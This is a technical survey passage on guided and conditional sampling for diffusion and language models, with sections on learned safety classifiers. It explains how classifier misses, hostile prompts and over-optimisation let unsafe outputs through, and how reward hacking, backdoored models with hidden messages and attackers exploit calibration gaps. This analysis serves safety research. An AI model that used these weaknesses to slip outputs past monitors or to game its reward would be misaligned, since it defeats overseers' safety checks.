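The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of particles K when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. For the four-particle example in the section on diffusion, it is 2.9. Subedi and colleagues note that, without resampling, ESS/K approaches 1/(1 + χ²) as K grows, where χ² measures how far the sampler's paths are from the correct ones. In the example with random factors, 1 + χ² grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, so after 20 steps ESS/K is 0.8^20, or about 1%, and 64 particles are effectively reduced to one. For an unguided sampler that tests only finished outputs, the limit of ESS/K is ρ.

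A high effective sample size doesn't prove that a sampler is working. In the example with no early signal, it stays at 32 until the final test. The sampler from the first section that always returns D gives every particle the same weight, so its effective sample size is as high as possible, although it never produces C.

Resampling restores equal weights but reduces diversity. In the checkpoint example, only about three of the 32 particles pass the first checkpoint, so all later particles descend from those few. Resampling loses ancestors even when it isn't needed. Drawing 32 particles with replacement from 32 equally weighted ones leaves about 20 distinct particles on average. If a sampler did this at every step, all its particles would share a single ancestor after about 60 steps.

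Gleich and Schmidler counted the surviving ancestors for CIFAR10, where their main experiment used 16 particles. Their sampler's final particles came from 6.1 ancestors on average and included 8.5 distinct images of the right class. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler, at its standard guidance strength, kept 2.3 ancestors and produced 1.1 such images. With guidance an eighth as strong, it kept 5.6 ancestors but still produced only 1.2 such images.

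Samplers therefore often resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, which was half the number of particles in one test by Subedi and colleagues. After resampling, they also apply a few Markov chain steps that move identical copies apart while approximately preserving the target distribution. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses the same combination for language models. However, a few small moves are unlikely to recover a distant cluster whose particles have all disappeared.

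### What the error bounds require

Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling*, prove a bound for diffusion models with a finite number of particles. It applies to any average that the sampler estimates, such as a mean or the probability of an event. In simplified form,

typical error ≤ a/√K + starting-noise error + step-size error + score error + weight error.

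Only the first term shrinks as particles are added, and going from 8 particles to 64 divides it by only 2.8. The starting-noise, step-size and score errors appear because the target here is the real data conditioned on S rather than p_S. The weight error is zero if the sampler can compute its weights exactly. In a test with four Gaussian clusters, the error fell at about the expected rate as particles were added, but levelled off if the sampler used finite steps or a slightly wrong score. Errors made early in generation affected the result less than later ones.

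The theorem's main assumptions are:

- The functions that set the weights are bounded and strictly positive. A hard test returns zero, so the theorem covers a smoothed constraint but not the test itself.
- The learned score pulls distant samples back toward the centre, and its size grows at most in proportion to the distance.
- The data have a smooth density that is positive everywhere. Pixel values confined to a fixed range do not satisfy this.
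- The denoising steps are short enough.

Further conditions limit how much the weights can vary. The constant a depends on the expected future weight of a typical particle, so it can be very large when success is rare. We therefore can't calculate the error for 8 or 64 particles from the 1/√K rate alone.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give a more explicit bound for language models. If the sampler draws one output by weight after n steps, its total variation distance from the target is at most

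n · √(C · (1 + χ²) / K).

Here C is the largest factor by which one step can raise h, and χ² measures how far the estimates of h distort the intermediate distributions. Even with perfect estimates and C = 2, the bound at 64 particles exceeds 1 for any text of six or more steps. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 for 100 steps would take two million particles. A step can be a block of several tokens, which reduces n but usually raises C.

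Resampling itself accounts for part of this computation. Golowich and colleagues prove that standard sequential Monte Carlo, which draws from the base model and then resamples, can need a number of particles proportional to √n even with the true h. Their modified version accepts or rejects each proposed step separately, so with the true h it samples exactly using one particle.

Errors in h can cost far more. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, assume that each estimate is within a factor 1 + ε of the average of the next step's estimates, and that the estimate never rises or falls by more than a factor L in one step. They prove that the following number of particles is enough for a distance of δ:

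K = L⁶ · n · (1 + ε)^(6(n−1)) / (2δ).

With L = 2, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is 32,000 for perfect estimates, 12 million at ε = 0.01 and about 10^29 at ε = 0.1. Zhu and Lu also prove that the worst-case computation for any sampler grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2n/3), which is about 570 at ε = 0.1. The true requirement at ε = 0.1 could lie anywhere between these two values, but both formulas grow exponentially with n unless ε shrinks roughly as 1/n.

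The number of particles needed also depends on how error is measured. Any finite set of particles has a total variation distance of 1 from a continuous distribution, because that distribution gives zero probability to the points the particles occupy. *A perturbation theory for Feynman-Kac models and their particle interpretations* (2026) therefore compares cumulative distributions. Under stability conditions, the number of particles needed to keep this error small throughout a run grows only logarithmically with the run's length.

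### Some distributions cannot be conditioned quickly

No algorithm can avoid heavy computation in every case. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no fast algorithm can invert them, and much of cryptography relies on their existence.

Suppose each data point is a pair (s, f(s)), where s is a random string of bits and f is a one-way function. Generating a pair is easy because we can choose s and then compute f(s). But generating a pair whose second half equals a given value requires finding an s that f maps to that value, so a fast conditional sampler would invert f.

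A diffusion model must also represent this distribution, and the scores of the simple pairs might be hard to compute at moderate noise. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode each bit of f(s) in the position of a fine grid of allowed values, shifting the grid by half a spacing when the bit changes. Enough noise blurs the grid completely, and very little noise leaves the nearest grid point easy to find. A network of moderate size can then approximate the score at every noise level, and ordinary sampling is fast.

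If one-way functions exist, then for some such distributions every algorithm needs more than polynomial time to condition even approximately on noisy measurements of some coordinates. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, conditioning takes time exponential in the number of measurements, and rejection sampling is close to the best possible method. Gupta and colleagues conclude that sequential Monte Carlo would then need exponentially many particles.

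*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for language models without cryptography. It counts next-token requests, and the sampler only has to find one valid text that the model could write, not sample valid texts in the right proportions. In the paper's example, a text has D bits and is valid if it contains an even number of 1s. The model chooses all but the last bit by fair coin flips, then sets the last bit to make the number of 1s odd, unless the earlier bits match a secret string. Finding a valid text therefore requires finding the secret string, which takes at least 2^(D−1) requests on average, or 524,288 for 20 bits.

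Botta and colleagues then add a process verifier, which checks whether a partial text can still be completed within the constraint. If the only allowed text is a string of D zeros and the model flips fair coins, rejection sampling takes D · 2^D requests on average. Checking each bit with the verifier and redrawing the failures takes an average of 2D. For 20 bits, that is about 21 million requests with rejection sampling and 40 with the verifier.

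Such a verifier is the same kind of checker that token masking uses, so it can help find a valid text quickly but still produce valid texts in the wrong proportions. It would not help with the secret string either, because any 19 bits can be completed to an even total, though not by this model. That problem requires h, which depends on the model as well as the constraint. A process verifier can also be hard to build. Botta and colleagues show that generation is NP-hard when the allowed texts are the solutions of a knapsack problem, in which chosen weights must add up to a given total. A perfect verifier would make generation easy, but it would have to solve the knapsack problem.

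These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every model and constraint, but they do not imply that a particular constraint is hard. In both constructions, the way to satisfy the constraint stays hidden until it is too late to guide the sample, as in the first column of the table at the start. A partially generated weather map, by contrast, contains information about whether July will be hot. Real tasks can resemble either case, and a pilot run can help to distinguish them. Gleich and Schmidler use one to find the stage at which the weights begin to differ.

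### Backtracking with an imperfect verifier

In practice, a learned verifier supplies an estimate ĥ, whose small errors can build up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model writes a, b and c with equal probability and the constraint forbids c. Suppose ĥ is 10% too high after every a and correct after every b. A sampler that weights tokens by ĥ then writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance between the sampler's output distribution and p_S is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000.

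The VGB algorithm corrects this by sometimes deleting the last token. From a partial text, it adds token v with weight p(v | prefix) · ĥ(prefix + v) or deletes the last token with weight ĥ(prefix). Half the time it leaves the text unchanged, which ensures that the random walk converges to a stationary distribution.

In the long run, the walk steps from a text x to the same text without its last token as often as it steps back, at a rate proportional to p(x) · ĥ(x). A finished text has no other neighbour, so the walk visits it in proportion to the same product. If the final check is exact, this product is p(x) for an allowed text and 0 for a forbidden one. The finished texts therefore follow p_S exactly in the long run, whatever errors ĥ makes on unfinished texts.

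If ĥ is always within a constant factor of h, the walk needs about n² steps to get close to this state. It is then at a finished text in only about one of n attempts, so each output takes about n³ steps in total, or a million for 100 tokens, ignoring constants. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a change that reduces the total to about n². The bound of Golowich and colleagues also implies about n³ operations, from n² particles taking n steps each, but the particles can run in parallel. Under that bound, reducing the error tenfold requires 100 times as many particles, whereas VGB needs only a logarithmic number of extra steps to reduce its error.

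The constant-factor assumption requires ĥ to be zero at every dead end and nowhere else, which a neural network rarely achieves. Under a weaker condition on the average ratio between ĥ and h, Rohatgi and colleagues prove only that VGB gives most typical outputs a reasonable share of probability, after a number of steps that grows as n⁵. They also show that no efficient algorithm can succeed given only a bound on the difference between ĥ and h. Training on squared error, as both FUDGE and Guo and colleagues do, controls that difference only on average.

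In the experiments, the walk stopped at the first finished text, which saves time but loses the guarantee. On the task with a, b and c, VGB was closer to p_S than choosing tokens by ĥ, and its advantage was larger for longer texts. On Python test cases, the error in the length distribution fell from 92.2 to 69.8, while the other two measures barely changed. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits mostly came with extra computation. In one comparison on strings of brackets, other methods were allowed as many model queries as VGB, and none beat it on both accuracy and variety.

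### When rejection wins

Many published comparisons do not use equal compute. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that four particles raised Dream-7B's average score from 51.9 to 56.4 compared with a single sample. Golowich and colleagues compared 32 particles with the best of 32 independent answers on 500 mathematics problems, and the particles did at least as well on the vast majority. But the verifier had seven billion parameters, while the model generating the answers had only about one billion. Sequential Monte Carlo ran the verifier throughout generation, whereas best-of-32 needs it only for finished answers.

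On ten of these problems, Golowich and colleagues also sharpened the verifier's scores. This often made the sampler more accurate even though it moved further from the correct intermediate distributions. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also make the sampler miss some correct answers.

Gleich and Schmidler did match running times in the ImageNet comparison described earlier, in which guidance with retries did better on average. The success rates by class show where the advantage changes hands:

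| Class | One guided image | Guidance with retries, equal time | Sequential Monte Carlo, four particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamster | 8.0% | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| Tandem bicycle | 10.2% | 35.1% | 47.6% |
| Kuvasz (a dog breed) | 12.9% | 66.9% | 63.0% |
| Flamingo | 20.0% | 73.7% | 57.0% |
| Golden retriever | 28.0% | 87.5% | 76.1% |
| Nematode | 40.6% | 95.7% | 75.6% |

The difference for hamsters is well within the margin of error, so sequential Monte Carlo is clearly better only for bicycles. On faces, where guidance alone was about 79% accurate, retrying it took 6.5 seconds per success, and sequential Monte Carlo took 88.3. Gleich and Schmidler also estimate that sequential Monte Carlo takes less time per success on ImageNet, 142 seconds against 230. But the success rates used in that estimate imply that one run takes about as long as generating two to four guided images, whereas the matched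 test allowed four to eight.

On CIFAR10, sequential Monte Carlo took 23.4 seconds per success and guidance took 68.5. The comparison omits plain rejection, which might be faster than both. If the base model draws the ten classes about equally often, rejection needs ten runs of 100 steps on average, or 1,000 network evaluations per accepted image. Sequential Monte Carlo uses 1,600 evaluations to move its 16 particles, before it estimates any weights. It returns several valid images from this computation, but they share ancestors, so they aren't independent draws from p_S as rejection's images are.

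The climate experiment of Subedi and colleagues shows the opposite case. With 1,024 particles, the typical error in the estimated probability was between 7% and 11% at all three levels of rarity. The same number of unguided samples would give errors of about 56%, 210% and 840%. Together with the reported speed-ups, these figures imply that one guided particle takes as much computation as seven or eight unguided samples. If the guided error stayed the same for more common events, unguided sampling would estimate the probability equally accurately with less computation once ρ exceeded about 2%.

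The threshold is much lower for a user who wants only one hot, dry July. At ρ = 0.00314, rejection needs 318 draws on average to find one, while a full sequential Monte Carlo run with 1,024 particles takes as much computation as about 7,700 draws. At ρ = 0.0000139, rejection needs about 72,000 draws, so sequential Monte Carlo takes less computation even for a single sample.

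## What is guaranteed when the constraint is a learned safety classifier?

A sampler enforces only the check it is given, however much computation it uses. If that check is a safety classifier, the constraint set S contains every output the classifier accepts, including unsafe outputs it misses. An exact sampler draws outputs from S with the same relative probabilities they have under the base model.

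### How the classifier's errors carry over

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of unsafe outputs and wrongly rejects 2% of safe ones. If a fraction u of the base model's outputs is unsafe, the acceptance probability is ρ = 0.05u + 0.98(1 − u), and the unsafe share of accepted outputs is 0.05u/ρ.

| Unsafe outputs from the base model | Accepted (ρ) | Unsafe share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.1% | 0.05% |
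| 10% | 88.7% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 14.3% | 31% |
| 99% | 5.9% | 83% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row of the table, so filtering with it divides the odds of an unsafe output by 19.6 each time. The unsafe share of accepted outputs therefore depends on the base model's unsafe rate. A hostile prompt can raise that rate from 10% to 90%, which raises the unsafe share of accepted outputs from 0.6% to 31%. Such a prompt may also raise the classifier's miss rate, which the table holds fixed.

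More computation does not help, because rejection sampling with unlimited draws gives exactly these shares. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe a similar limit when a model generates programs until one passes the unit tests. If the tests sometimes pass wrong programs, accuracy has a maximum that more attempts cannot raise. The three researchers also found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often less than ten.

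Retrying can make an unsafe output more likely. At u = 0.9, a system that draws once and refuses if the classifier rejects the output returns something unsafe for 4.5% of requests. This rises to 17% with up to five draws and 31% with unlimited draws. Refusing is therefore safer than retrying when a prompt produces many rejections.

A second classifier with the same error rates would reduce the 31% to 2.3% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two classifiers trained on similar data probably miss many of the same outputs, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

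Conditioning also excludes every safe output that the classifier wrongly rejects, as with the incomplete TypeScript checker. If the classifier rejects all medical diagrams, users never receive one.

Sequential Monte Carlo and VGB reach the target distribution in the limit despite errors in the estimates that guide them, and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) proves a similar result for a sampler that moves back and forth between noise levels. None of these methods can correct mistakes in the final check, because that check defines the target.

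### Why stronger optimisation makes the errors worse

Conditioning makes no output more than 1/ρ times as likely, so missed outputs become 1.13 times as likely at u = 0.1 and 7 times as likely at u = 0.9. It raises the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so a very high score doesn't make a missed output any more likely.

A method that keeps raising the score has no such limit. Suppose that 90% of the base model's outputs are safe and score 0.9, one in 10,000 is unsafe but scores 0.99, and the rest score 0.1. Conditioning on a score above 0.5 raises the share of these unsafe outputs from 0.010% to 0.011%. Tilting by the score to the power γ raises it to 0.03% at γ = 10, 1.3% at γ = 50 and 60% at γ = 100. Researchers call this effect over-optimisation or reward hacking.

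Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study reward hacking in best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n texts. Selection makes no text more than n times as likely, so the probability of a bad output is at most n times what it was without selection. Suppose that a text's true quality equals its score percentile, except that texts with the top 5% of scores have quality 0. The expected quality is then 0.45 for a single text and 0.62 for the best of four, but only 0.39 for the best of 16 and 0.04 for the best of 64.

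Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the expected true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem also allows quality to keep rising. Because there is at most one peak, their algorithm, HedgeTune, can find the best n from a sample of outputs with known true quality. It can also tune a softer rule that picks among the n texts at random, favouring higher scores. In a test where the score was wrong only for the top 5% of responses, the softer rule improved true quality by about 10% over best-of-n, from around 50 samples onward.

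The main objection is that the remedy requires knowing the true quality of a sample of outputs, which the score was meant to replace. In the more realistic experiment, the "true" quality came from another learned reward model.

### When guidance overshoots its own target

Guided diffusion can push samples toward high reward more strongly than the tilted distribution p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) requires, where r is a reward and λ its strength. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) attributes this to how many methods approximate the guidance. Exact guidance needs the logarithm of the average of exp(λ · r) over all possible completions of a partly generated sample, but many methods average over only a few. With a single completion, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the sampler performs gradient ascent on the expected reward.

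The Gaussian case has an exact solution. Suppose the base model's outputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is −(x − 10)², which is highest at x = 10.

| Strength λ | Mean of tilted distribution | Mean with guidance | Variance of tilted distribution | Variance with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 12.1 | 0.11 | 0.0003 |

The guided samples overshoot the point where the reward is highest, and at λ = 4 they are nearly identical to one another. Using k completions instead of one moves the samples by at most a multiple of √(log k), so the benefit grows very slowly with k.

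The same thing happens with images. When Dandapanthula and Boffi guided FLUX.1, a large text-to-image model, with a reward for blue pixels, the artist and candles in the prompt disappeared from the picture. When they used a reward for brightness in one corner, a welder disappeared from the scene.

The proposed remedy, reward damping, replaces the guidance strength λ with λ/(1 + 2λv), where v is the variance of the possible finished samples given the current noisy one. If v begins at 1 and λ = 4, the strength starts at 0.44 and rises to 4 as the image becomes clear. This gives the exact tilted distribution when the data are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. For real images, v depends on a setting the user must tune. On FLUX.1, damping kept the artist and the welder, and it matched or beat guidance with eight completions while using an eighth of the computation per step.

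Damping cannot help if the reward has no gradient. Suppose half of the samples lie in each of two clusters, and the reward is constant within each cluster but higher in the first, as with a yes-or-no safety verdict. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that this kind of guidance leaves the clusters at 50% each, with any finite number of completions. By contrast, the best of n samples falls in the first cluster with probability 1 − 2^(−n), or about 94% at n = 4.

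Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, instead use sequential Monte Carlo with tempering, which gradually increases the weight on the reward. Like damping, this brings the samples closer to the tilted distribution. But if the reward is too high for an unsafe image, the tilted distribution gives that image too much probability, and more accurate sampling does not fix this.

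### Safe Text Embedding Guidance

A safety score can also distort the distribution even when it ranks outputs correctly by safety. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that guiding an image with a safety score gives the right distribution only if the score is proportional to the true probability that the image is safe.

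For example, if two images are equally likely before conditioning and their true probabilities of being safe are 0.9 and 0.6, conditioning gives them shares of 60% and 40%. Squaring the probabilities keeps the ranking but changes the shares to 69% and 31%. A hard threshold avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, so squaring every score along with the threshold leaves S unchanged.

Na and colleagues therefore guide the prompt instead of the image. At each step, their sampler predicts the clean image, scores it with a safety function g, and adjusts the text embedding c, the numerical representation of the prompt:

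c ← c + η · ∇_c g(predicted clean image),

where η is a step size. In a two-dimensional test with a score that ranked points correctly but had the wrong shape, guiding the embedding distorted the distribution less than guiding the sample directly.

This does not make the method exact. According to their theorem, the method behaves like guidance with a safety probability of

exp(η · ∇_c g · ∇_c log p_t(x | c)),

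which is not the success probability h. The derivation also differentiates through the change in the embedding, whereas the sampler's network treats the new embedding as fixed. The formula therefore does not exactly describe the sampler.

The method still prevents many unsafe images. On adversarial prompts for nudity, 8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images were safe without protection, 36% with SAFREE, 76% with Safe Latent Diffusion, and 79% to 92% with text embedding guidance. Na and colleagues used the NudeNet detector both to guide generation and to grade the images. They acknowledge that this may bias the results, and they repeated the grading with a different detector. The two detectors sometimes disagreed, but the method still outperformed the alternatives when they changed the images by similar amounts.

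In the violence tests, CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, supplied the guidance, and GPT-4o graded the results. On FLUX, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, the share of safe images rose from 4–12% to 68–77% at the strongest settings. Because a separate model did the grading, the improvement was not specific to CLIP, but about a quarter to a third of the images remained unsafe. Computing the gradients also raises memory use for a batch of four images from 8 gigabytes to 45, or about half that at lower numerical precision.

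### Testing on held-out samples

A developer can bound the rate of unsafe outputs by having people label a random sample of the finished system's outputs. If the true violation rate is v, the chance of seeing no violations in 3,000 independent samples is (1 − v)^3000. This chance falls to 5% at v = 0.1%, so if the labelers find no violations, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The bound holds for any sampler, regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

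A test-based bound on the rate of unsafe outputs requires correct labels, a system that stays unchanged after the test, and test prompts drawn from the same distribution as the prompts in use. The last condition is the most likely to fail. An average rate of 0.1% is compatible with one prompt in a thousand that always produces an unsafe output, and an attacker can send that prompt repeatedly. Very low rates also take many labelled samples to establish. A bound of one in a million requires about three million with no violations.

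### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends this kind of test to tests with some violations and to risks that take any value between 0 and 1. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, apply it to language models. They measure the average risk r on N calibration prompts and find the larger value b that satisfies

r · log(r/b) + (1 − r) · log((1 − r)/(1 − b)) = log(1/δ)/N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average risk is at most b. A second bound comes from the binomial distribution, and the smaller of the two is used. With N = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives the same 0.1% as above for r = 0 and about 6% for r = 5%.

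Under a second theorem, a developer can divide δ among several settings, test each one, and keep those that pass. With ten settings and no violations, the bound rises from 0.10% to 0.18%. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets thresholds on several scores at once, so a system can control both harmfulness and uncertainty.

The theorems assume that the calibration prompts resemble the prompts in use. The proof bounds only the average over prompts, although Kang and colleagues state the result as if it covered each response.

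A more serious problem is that they define risk as one minus the probability that the guardrail, a safety classifier for text, gives to "safe". The certificate therefore covers the guardrail's scores for the outputs, not their actual harm. In the earlier example, every accepted output passes the classifier, so a risk that counts only the classifier's rejections would be zero even when 31% of the accepted outputs are unsafe. In their tests on two sets of harmful requests, the measured risk stayed below the certified limit of 0.10 at every setting, but they measured it with the same guardrail. The mathematics works for any risk between 0 and 1, so using human labels instead would remove this objection.

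Kang and colleagues' generator writes one claim at a time, usually about a sentence long. If the guardrail flags a claim, the generator deletes it and writes another. They also state that the outputs follow the base model's distribution restricted to accepted texts, provided that whenever the guardrail flags the beginning of a text, it also flags the whole text.

Rewriting only the rejected claim does not give exact conditioning, for the same reason that token masking is biased. Suppose that a text has two claims and the first is equally likely to be A or B. The guardrail accepts either one, then accepts 90% of the second claims that follow A and 10% of those that follow B. Under exact conditioning, 90% of the accepted texts begin with A. When the generator rewrites only the second claim until it is accepted, 50% begin with A.

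Some theorems allow the prompts to change after calibration. *C-RAG* (2024) proves risk bounds of this kind for language models that look up documents before answering. In general, if the new distribution of prompts is within a total variation distance of ε from the old one, the average risk rises by at most ε. A shift of 0.05 would raise a bound of 0.1% to 5.1%. Such bounds are of little use against an attacker, who can choose prompts that almost never appeared in the calibration set, making ε close to 1.

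### Almost sure safety relative to a learned cost

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) claim a much stronger guarantee than low average risk. They give each response a safety budget and use a learned model to assign a cost to every token. If the budget is 10 and the first four tokens cost 3, 4, 2 and 2, the remaining budget falls to 7, 3, 1 and then −1. A response that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty.

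The theorem concerns the policy, or rule for choosing tokens, with the lowest expected penalty. If this expected penalty is finite, the policy stays within the budget with probability one, because any chance of exceeding the budget and incurring the infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite.

The theorem assumes that:

- Costs are never negative, so a response cannot earn back its budget.
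- The model's internal state contains everything needed to determine the costs and the next state.
- Some policy has a finite expected penalty for the given prompt.
- The system has found the optimal policy.

The working system, InferenceGuard, does not meet the last condition. It samples several continuations at a time, uses a small network to predict which ones will stay within the budget, and replaces the infinite penalty with a large number. It kept 91.04% of responses within the budget with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and all of them with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. About 9% of Alpaca-7B's responses therefore violated a constraint that, by the theorem, the optimal policy almost surely satisfies.

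A simpler procedure gives the same formal guarantee that no returned response is over budget. It computes the cost of the finished response and refuses if that cost exceeds the budget, which requires no optimal policy.

The strongest objection to both procedures is that the budget limits a learned cost, which can be low for a harmful response. The optimal policy also maximises a reward within the budget instead of sampling from p_S, so a harmful response to which the cost model assigns a low cost could receive all the probability if its reward is high enough. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work and say that their method does not eliminate the risk of adversarial manipulation.

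### Agreement among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid the classifier altogether. Their method uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, draws an output, and computes the probability that every model gives to that output. It then accepts the output with probability

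(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the sampler has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains. Suppose two safe models give an output probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, and a compromised third model gives it 0.9. With s = 2, the sampler accepts that output with probability 0.025/0.317, or about 8%. The sampler always accepts an output to which all three models give the same probability.

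By the main theorem, for any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If two of three models produce a certain harm once in a million outputs, with R = 30 the sampler produces it at most 30 times in a million, whatever the third model does. The theorem covers harms that nobody can detect or define, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary image. It also holds for each prompt separately, so it does not depend on a test distribution.

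The bound is informative only if s of the models are safe on the given prompt. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models. They also warn that the risk can accumulate over repeated outputs.

Avoiding abstention requires the safe models' output distributions to overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives to that output. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% at R = 10 and 4% at R = 30.

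In the image experiment, two sources were ordinary samples from the same model, and the third hid a card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. With 30 trials, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%. The two safe sources also had identical distributions, which made agreement much easier than it would be for independently trained models.

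For long texts, the overlap can be tiny even if both safe models are harmless. Suppose a text contains 100 independent choices between two equally good words. One safe model picks the first word 50% of the time and the other picks it 90% of the time, so their overlap is below 0.002%. If the third model never writes anything the other two would, the sampler needs at least 140,000 rounds on average to accept an output. Setting R that high would raise the risk bound from one in a million to 14%.
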